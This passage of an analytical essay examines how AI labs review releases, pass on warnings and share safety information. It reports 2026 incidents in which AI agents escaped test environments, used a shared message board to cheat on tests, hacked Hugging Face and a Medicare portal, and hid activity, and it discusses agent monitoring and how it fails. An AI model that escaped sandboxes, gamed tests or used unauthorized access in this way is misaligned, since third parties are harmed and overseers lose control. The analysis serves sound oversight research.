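Labs could tell each other what they found. In the example where one model in ten is unsafe, a model that a lab's own reviewer has approved has about a 2% chance of being unsafe. That chance rises to 16% if one rival rejected the same model and to 61% if two did, assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently. A lab that knew about the rejections would probably review the model again. But people can still disagree after sharing all their evidence, and sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share.

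A lab can also correct for the problem without talking to anyone. Its decision to release matters most when every other lab has decided against, so it should ask how good the model is likely to be in that case. In Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical example, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever acting looks better than not acting. If four people are able to act, each should do so only if it looks better by at least one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can seldom do such calculations.

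Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let a group, an institution or one chosen person decide. If the five labs held a majority vote and obeyed it, 99% of safe models would pass and only about 6% of unsafe ones. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended some genetic engineering research until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. Bostrom and colleagues warn that following national laws can move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most permissive country then decides. The outcome also depends on who votes, since five labs might all favour a release that most of the people it affected would oppose.

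Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their peers, which counts against their own advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that defiance may have been useful mainly because past societies were too conformist. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes their concession about past progress.

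In AI, the case for deferring to others is much stronger when a lab wants to publish a model's parameters than when an employee wants to warn the public about the model. Either could act without their peers' consent, but other people can investigate a warning and dismiss it if it is wrong.

### Careless, pressured and slow reviewers

The 4% figure also assumes that a reviewer is just as careful when someone else will check the same model. Sah and Stiglitz show in a second version of their model that reviewers may reasonably lower their standards when every project needs two approvals, since each knows that the other is checking too. If both relaxed until they passed 45% of unsafe models, requiring both approvals would let through 20%, the same as one careful reviewer. (They would also pass more safe models, so the change isn't all bad.)

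The reviewers in this version tell each other only "yes" or "no". A lab can do better if the first reviewer also writes down whether she nearly said no or ran out of time to test the model's coding tools.

Pressure can make a second approval worthless. If the second reviewer depends on the chief executive for their job and always agrees with the first reviewer, 20% of unsafe models pass despite the two signatures. The same happens if both reviewers read the same summary and it leaves out the most worrying test. To get a real second opinion, a lab has to let the second reviewer run their own tests.

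The model also leaves out time. A second approval might take three weeks, during which engineers change the AI system and the first approval goes out of date. That delay is usually tolerable before a release or a restart, but an emergency shutdown shouldn't need a second approval.

A lab can also release a model to only some users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release in which defenders get a new model first, while attackers still have the previous generation. It finds that the benefit depends on how much better the new model is than the last one. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This kind of limited release might suit some models that reviewers disagree about.

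It is unclear whether any lab has published how often its reviewers disagree. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay, but nobody can calculate how often it does so without knowing how many models it considered. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls for release decisions to be recorded as they are made. In the example above, reviewers with independent mistakes would disagree on about 19% of models, while reviewers who shared half their verdicts would disagree on about 10%. A low disagreement rate could also mean that most of the models were easy to judge, so a lab would need to record which approved models later caused harm.

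## Whether warnings reach the people who can act

Even a careful reviewer can only judge the information she receives. In May and June 2026, OpenAI staff saw signs that the company's agents were getting out of their test environments, weeks before those agents attacked another company. Nobody seems to have told the staff to keep quiet. The people in charge of responding to incidents either didn't hear about the signs or didn't realise what they meant.

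### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a failure of this kind in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the engineers' own managers withdrew the advice, and the officials who gave the final go-ahead never heard about the argument.

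Vaughan went through the records and concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, although the obvious explanation is that they hid a danger to protect the schedule. If staff settled a concern at one level, they didn't have to report it to the next, and by the end of the evening this one officially counted as settled. She called the general problem structural secrecy. When an organisation divides work among specialists, each of them sees only a part, and each report up the line leaves something out, so the meaning of a signal can get lost without anyone concealing it.

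Vaughan also asked why people who had seen damaged seals on earlier flights weren't more alarmed. Some of the signals were mixed, because several good flights followed a bad one. Others were weak, meaning informal or ambiguous. Others had become routine, so that people no longer took them for warnings at all. (Vaughan later helped the Columbia investigators, who found much the same pattern.)

After an accident, it is easy to pick out the memo that mattered, but the people who received it also had hundreds that didn't. Vaughan's explanation can also excuse too much, since people designed the reporting rules and could have changed them.

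### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented AI case. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help with their test problems. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

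The dates in the table come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
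| 5–6 July | After a server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked some of the agents' routes |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped that there was a message board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 10–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI connected its tests with an attack on Hugging Face | The tests continued |
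| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials | It stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |
| 21–25 July | The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI shut down the main model and its relatives |

At least two groups at OpenAI therefore knew about the message board before the leaders of incident response did. The tests stopped 55 days after the first sighting. A panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly also examined the incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's finding that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

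Vaughan's three kinds of signal fit these weeks rather well. In May the signal was weak, because one team had noticed something odd in one part of a large research operation. By late June it probably looked routine, because the agents were taking a hacking test and an alert about hacking may have seemed like a sign that the test was working. In early July it was mixed, because the server had failed but the repair appeared to succeed. The day after testing resumed, agents set up a new message board.

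The decision on 27 June looks like the best chance OpenAI missed. Its responders had traced the alert to a particular test and knew the agents were communicating, and the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. OpenAI doesn't say whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves, or who received their advice. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had real authority either way, because the test continued as they had advised.

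OpenAI's explanation is that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. A security responder would ask whether an intruder had got in and whether data was leaving. An alignment researcher might have asked why agents meant to work alone had started helping each other. If only the security responder gets the alert, nobody asks the alignment researcher's question, which is a nearly pure example of structural secrecy.

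The two companies also spoke on 17 July without working out what had happened. OpenAI was inquiring as a possible victim, so it had no reason to describe its own tests. Three days later, it told Hugging Face about some credentials that its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Each company had part of the answer, and they worked out the rest within a day of comparing specifics.

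OpenAI then halted the hacking tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with that family of models, except one little-used version, which it found and shut down on 29 July. It ended training of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and its leaders paused other training in August. So someone had the authority to stop the work and was willing to use it. Most of the delay came before anyone with that authority understood what was happening.

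### How far outsiders can check this account

OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, studying what the agents did. The period they were given excludes the May sighting and the decision of 27 June, so the public relies mostly on OpenAI to know how its staff behaved in those weeks.

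Parts of OpenAI's account are easier to believe because they embarrass the company. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* quotes the company's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others.

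But the account was probably incomplete. Working from traces left by OpenAI's agents, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that they had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site's servers as early as 13 May. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that researchers who reviewed the activity said it went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Nobody found evidence that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

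People also disagree about what kind of failure it was. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel sees a more serious possibility, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel makes ordinary corporate failures look like a technical mystery. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of how OpenAI set the system up, because it gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly.

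Both could be true, since a company can train a badly behaved model and also supervise it badly. The choice between them matters little to how warnings are passed on, because somebody saw the unauthorised activity in May either way. Tucker and colleagues do have a strong point about responsibility. If every sentence about the incident has only an agent as its subject, no reader will ask who decided to restart the tests.

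Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy that would fit the decision of 27 June. A lab would record each consequential decision before acting on it, including who made it and how that person answered any challenge. If someone overrode a warning, the record would name them. An outside supervisor would see who had objected but the public wouldn't, so junior staff could speak up more safely. But the record would help only when somebody recognised they had a decision to make, and the team that saw the May traffic might not have.

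### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, which was supposed to research public spending on medicine, got into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Australian ministers described the damage as minor but were angry about how long it took to find out.

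Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. The agent got into the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of it on 19 September.

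It therefore took 92 days for news of the event to reach the top of the Australian government. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before anyone in the Australian government did, and for the last nine days only part of that government knew. Three different faults caused these delays, and fixing one wouldn't have fixed the others.

The first delay occurred because OpenAI had a record of what the agent did but hadn't looked at it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began its wider review only after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed among billions of other runs.

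OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since wrongly blaming its own model would have wasted the agency's time. But a company can send a short first notice while it checks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a weak source because it is an aggregator's copy, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government was formally told. Nothing public shows whether Altman knew about the incident by then. If the meeting took place, OpenAI still sent the news by email to a public inbox even though its chief executive had been in direct contact with the deputy prime minister.

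That inbox caused much of the third delay. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 am to an address Services Australia keeps for reports of security flaws. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and began testing the claim after the weekend. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the staff treated it as one. They don't seem to have been slow for an ordinary flaw report. If OpenAI had written in the subject line that its AI agent had broken into the agency's server, the message might have reached a minister the same day.

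Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September and ordered a Rapid Review. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several of them. The review recommended that Australia consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misbehaving AI and break-ins by agents. It also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and flaws, and considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. HeadTopics mentions a possible offence of failing to prevent such harm.

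A reporting deadline would help with the 29 days, because it normally starts when a company discovers an incident, but it wouldn't help with the 54 days before that unless the law also required companies to look for incidents. The protection for companies that come forward also matters, because a lab that expects punishment for what it finds in its old records has a reason not to search them. The government also announced plans for a new regulator and compulsory security controls, but had not yet decided what would count as an incident or how fast a company must report one.

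### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests of its own models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and got into real organisations' systems without permission.

Anthropic already had the transcripts, and OpenAI gave it a reason to read them and an idea of what to look for. Casual spot checks would almost certainly have missed the four incidents. If each had appeared in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

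Involving another company may also have made the incidents easier to miss. When a lab supplies the model and an outside firm supplies the test environment, each can assume the other is watching the traffic. Vaughan described the same division of labour, but here it is between two organisations with no common superior.

The warning reached Anthropic through a public announcement, at the same time as everyone else. The announcement also greatly embarrassed OpenAI. A lab that had found a similar problem before anyone was hurt would have been under much less pressure to announce it, and its rivals would still not have been looking for it. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

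### Ways around a superior

If an engineer understands what she has seen and tells her manager, but the manager doesn't act, she can use an internal reporting line, which ideally leads to someone outside her chain of command. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also planned a separate route to the board for complaints about that officer, which is sensible because the officer would be unlikely to pursue a complaint about their own conduct.

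California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. The law also forbids developers to punish certain staff for telling a superior, the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

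Those limits exclude a lot. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains servers may fall outside it. She would also need good grounds to believe that the danger was that large. Somebody who noticed agents leaving each other odd notes in May 2026 could hardly have claimed that. (Another Californian law protects employees in general who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.)

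The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. An organisation that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally respond within three months. The directive also protects people who go public if nobody acted on their earlier report or if the danger to the public is imminent. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. But many of the risks that worry lab staff break no law. Three months is also a long time, given that the whole Hugging Face affair took two months from the first sighting to the shutdown.

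Contracts can discourage people from speaking out even where the law protects them. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to allow anonymous warnings to boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity.

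Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and labs have good reasons for them, since a detailed warning can also help an attacker or a competitor. Neither the Californian nor the European law gives an engineer a protected way to warn a friend at another lab, or the company her own lab's agents are attacking. If somebody at OpenAI had wanted to warn Hugging Face directly in May, she would probably have needed permission.

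Some people resign and say why. Euronews (2026) reported two cases from February. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril", from AI and other crises. Zoe Hitzig, who had just left OpenAI, said she had "deep reservations" about its strategy. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", a phrase that Rosenbacke and colleagues quote.

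A resignation is fairly credible as a warning because the person gives up a job and often a lot of money. The public learns that a well-informed person was worried, but usually not which model, test or decision was at fault, partly because the person is still bound to keep secrets. Nobody therefore knows what in particular to stop. The person also loses access to further information, and the company loses someone who was willing to object. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, stayed in his job and said that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and outsiders learned at least as much from him as from those who left.

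All of these channels are designed for people who know that something is wrong and meet resistance. Nothing published about the Hugging Face incident suggests that anyone was in that position. The team that saw the traffic in May and the on-call staff in June needed to understand what they were looking at more than they needed protection from their bosses. Better whistleblower laws are worth having for other reasons, but they probably would not have prevented this attack.

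### Hierarchy, networks and monitoring

In the Hugging Face case, staff close to the problem made the decision on 27 June, and they got it wrong. Nothing published suggests that a manager overruled a worried expert, as the booster company's managers did before the Challenger launch. Even if the news never reached the top, the case doesn't clearly support critics of hierarchy. Deference to expertise works well on aircraft carriers, but it depends on people knowing which kind of expertise a problem calls for. A stricter hierarchy, in which every sign of agents leaving their environment had to go to a senior person, might have done better.

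It might also have overwhelmed that person. OpenAI is now building a system to monitor agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, the system pages someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also plans to spell out who decides on pausing, isolating and restarting systems, which suggests this was not clear enough before.

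The most useful part of the new rule is that it changes the default. The June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that stopping was unnecessary. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a lab runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert in one of every 10,000. Staff would get 100 false alerts a day and, at half an hour each, spend 50 hours on them. People in that position start to dismiss alerts quickly, and the alerts become routine signals in Vaughan's sense.

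OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but it is easier to build a monitor for an attack after studying it. An alert also has to reach someone who takes it seriously, and OpenAI did receive an alert on 27 June.

Networks did slightly better than hierarchies in these cases, but mainly because they supplied missing facts. Hugging Face had evidence that let OpenAI identify its own agents, an independent researcher found activity that OpenAI had not fully described, and Anthropic learned what to look for from a competitor. None of the three could stop OpenAI's tests. The contacts also worked only when somebody asked the right question, as the fruitless exchange of 17 July shows.

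The argument between hierarchy and network is mostly irrelevant to Anthropic's four incidents and to the weeks before OpenAI discovered the Medicare access, because nobody seems to have known what was happening and so there was no warning to pass on. Better channels could have shortened only the last 38 days of the Medicare delay, when first OpenAI and then part of the Australian government knew about the access. A lab that runs more agents than its staff can watch needs automatic monitoring before a better reporting line.

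All of this evidence comes from failures that became public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These show that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't an isolated event, but not how often warnings fail. Suppose staff raise 200 serious warnings in a year, 190 reach the right person in time, and two of the other ten lead to a public incident. An outsider would see two failures and none of the successes. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare success that outsiders could see, because OpenAI had planned a launch and had to explain why it didn't happen.

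The sample also over-represents labs that search for incidents and publish what they find. Anthropic has four incidents on its record because it searched 141,000 transcripts, and a lab that searched none would appear to have a better record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how many decisions staff challenged and how many changed as a result. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process.

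## Whether rival labs can share safety information

OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, but Anthropic began searching its own test records only after OpenAI's public disclosure in late July. A short private note in June would have let Anthropic start a few weeks earlier. It would also have revealed to a competitor that OpenAI was testing agents that could cooperate in ways nobody had planned. A lot of safety information is useful to rivals for both safety and competition. The labs' lawyers also worry about sharing it because American judges and officials are suspicious of agreements between rivals.

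### What already moves between labs

Rivals learn a good deal about each other without any agreement to share information. In *Regional Advantage*, Saxenian (1994) compared the technology companies of Silicon Valley with those along Route 128, the highway around Boston. Both regions struggled in the early 1980s, but Silicon Valley recovered much better. Saxenian attributed this to its engineers changing jobs often and discussing technical problems with friends at competing firms, while the big Boston companies kept their work in-house and expected loyalty.

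In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) traced part of the difference to employment law. A non-compete clause stops someone who leaves a company from joining a rival for a set time. Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable clauses, but California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. Each company would like to keep its own staff while hiring from its rivals. California's rule stopped companies from using non-competes to do this, and Gilson argued that the region gained as a result.

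Later evidence partly supports him. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers unusually often both in Silicon Valley and elsewhere in California, which is consistent with state law being a cause. But it found no such pattern in other Californian industries, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures predate Meta's summer 2025 hiring campaign and don't show what knowledge departing employees took with them.

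People who move between labs may use their general skill but not their old employer's trade secrets, and the distinction is hard to enforce. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was keeping some departing staff in Britain out of rival companies for up to a year. Much of what they knew would be out of date by then, which is presumably why DeepMind imposed the delay.

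Ideas also spread between labs through publications. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which they intended as safety research. Five years later, a version of the method helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use and therefore popular. A company that wanted to release its safety research but withhold its commercial research would have had trouble classifying that paper.

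The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. In December 2025, AISI's trends report gave a range of roughly four to eight months. These estimates all predate the current models. They also overstate how much leaks from closed labs, to the extent that open developers make discoveries of their own.

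Keeping a training method secret may delay rivals by only a few months. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, along with its parameters and a description of how it had trained them. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek's researchers clearly did much of the work themselves.

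Engineers who change labs mostly spread knowledge of how to build better models. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic keeps her sense of which training methods work. If her old team's agents once got out of a test environment, she is much less likely to mention it, because it is a specific confidential fact and her new colleagues have no reason to ask. So rival labs probably catch up on ability faster than they learn about each other's accidents.

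### Secrecy inside the labs

The labs have responded by sharing less information with their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive work into "tents". While developing o1, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues who had also been let into the project. OpenAI had also kept some systems offline unless someone specifically approved an internet connection.

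Limiting knowledge of a new model to a small group makes theft harder, but it also makes it harder for safety staff to notice problems. A researcher outside that group who has seen strange behaviour in an older model can't ask whether the new one does the same, because she doesn't know what the new one is. Similarly, when OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, outside researchers lost some of the best evidence about why the model did what it did.

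Google DeepMind became more careful about publishing. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that the company had added layers of review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One of the researchers said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of looking hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that it doesn't block security research and tells other companies about flaws before publishing.

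If rivals are three to eight months behind, a six-month delay in publishing a paper about a weakness could mean that they have already built models with the same weakness by the time it comes out. A private warning would avoid most of that delay without revealing the whole method, but the lab would need a reason to send one.

### When it pays to share

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two labs decide each month whether to share their safety test results with each other. If both share, each gets a benefit of 3 that month, because both fix more problems. If both withhold, each gets 1. If only one withholds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, because the lab that withholds learns from its rival and gives nothing back. In a single month, each lab does better by withholding, whatever the other does.

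Repetition can change this. Suppose each lab shares until the other is caught withholding, and then never shares again. Let δ be the weight a lab gives to next month compared with this month. It is lower if the lab is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. A lab that always shares gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A lab that withholds gets 5 once and 1 every month after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

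Sharing is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

If the other lab takes two months to notice, the cheating lab gets 5 twice. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², so δ must be at least about 0.71. Slow detection makes sharing much harder to sustain. A lab that receives no warning in a given month can't easily tell whether its rival found nothing or kept quiet. The Frontier Model Forum could help by showing its members how many reports each one sends.

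Leaks can make sharing easier. A lab that withholds information gets 5 in the first month, instead of the 3 it would get by sharing. If staff moves and published research remove half of that advantage, it gets only 4. Sharing is then worthwhile if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ need only be at least one third.

But leaks also weaken the punishment for withholding. If enough information leaks to give two labs that both withhold 2 each instead of 1, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ and the threshold returns to 0.5. Which effect is larger depends on what leaks. Ability seems to leak more readily than news of accidents, so the first effect may well be stronger, though nobody has measured either.

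The threshold also depends on the kind of information. Withholding a jailbreak might be worth only 3.5, so sharing would hold at any δ above 0.2. Withholding a warning that reveals a breakthrough might be worth 9, so δ would have to be at least 0.75.

### Test results and slowdowns under American law

Labs that want to cooperate have to consider the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that judges condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

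An exchange of test results would normally fall under the rule of reason. If Anthropic tells Google that a certain prompt gets models to explain how to make nerve gas, each company still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. But if they agree not to release anything until both have fixed the problem, they are jointly limiting what customers can buy. Judges call this an output restriction and usually treat it as illegal per se.

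A lab can slow down alone without this antitrust risk, because the offence requires an agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the law to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a lab whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but large if the labs sign a contract. Alternatively, each lab could sign separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. That would be easier to defend than a contract between the labs, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

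A pause works better if labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and penalise anyone who cheats, but each of these steps is also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. A society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but labs would be unwise to count on it.

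The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. It covers work such as experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information, so it would help two labs that test models together. Judges must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying project, and if the partners have notified the government, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages instead of the usual three times the loss. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect labs that agree to pause development.

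Congress went further for computer security with a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences. The antitrust agencies had taken a similar view of such exchanges in a 2014 policy statement, which still appears on the Department of Justice's *Guidelines and Policy Statements* page. Felstead suggests that some warnings between AI labs might already qualify for the 2015 exemption, though he would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

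The table is a rough reading of how the commercial and legal risks compare.

| What the labs exchange or agree | What a rival learns | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its fix | Very little | Low |
| How agents escaped from a test | Something about the model and the test | Low |
| Safety scores of a released model | Little it couldn't find out as a customer | Low |
| Safety scores of an unreleased model | How strong the next product is, and perhaps when it is coming | Uncertain |
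| Planned release dates | The lab's timetable | High |
| A promise to delay if the others do | The timetable and the lab's priorities | Highest |

### Whether the labs need a waiver

In his September essay, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Business Today reports that he saw no need for a waiver. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he cited airlines, among others, as competitors that help each other with safety.

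Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems. Lehane was talking about companies working together on safety, which the law mostly allows. Amodei also wanted the labs to agree on checkpoints for new models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that he raised possible limits on computing power and on the use of AI to improve AI. The firm distinguishes between an agreement to slow down and an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. A judge would see these very differently, even if the labs had the same motive for both.

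Officials have mostly agreed with OpenAI that labs don't need a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. He said on 17 September that none had asked for a meeting, and that the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

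Either that changed within weeks, or the labs had already spoken to other officials. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond a waiver for certain conversations.

### The suspicion of entrenchment

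Andrew Ferguson was much less welcoming than Woodward. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust law with the Justice Department. In September he said that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for barriers against challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

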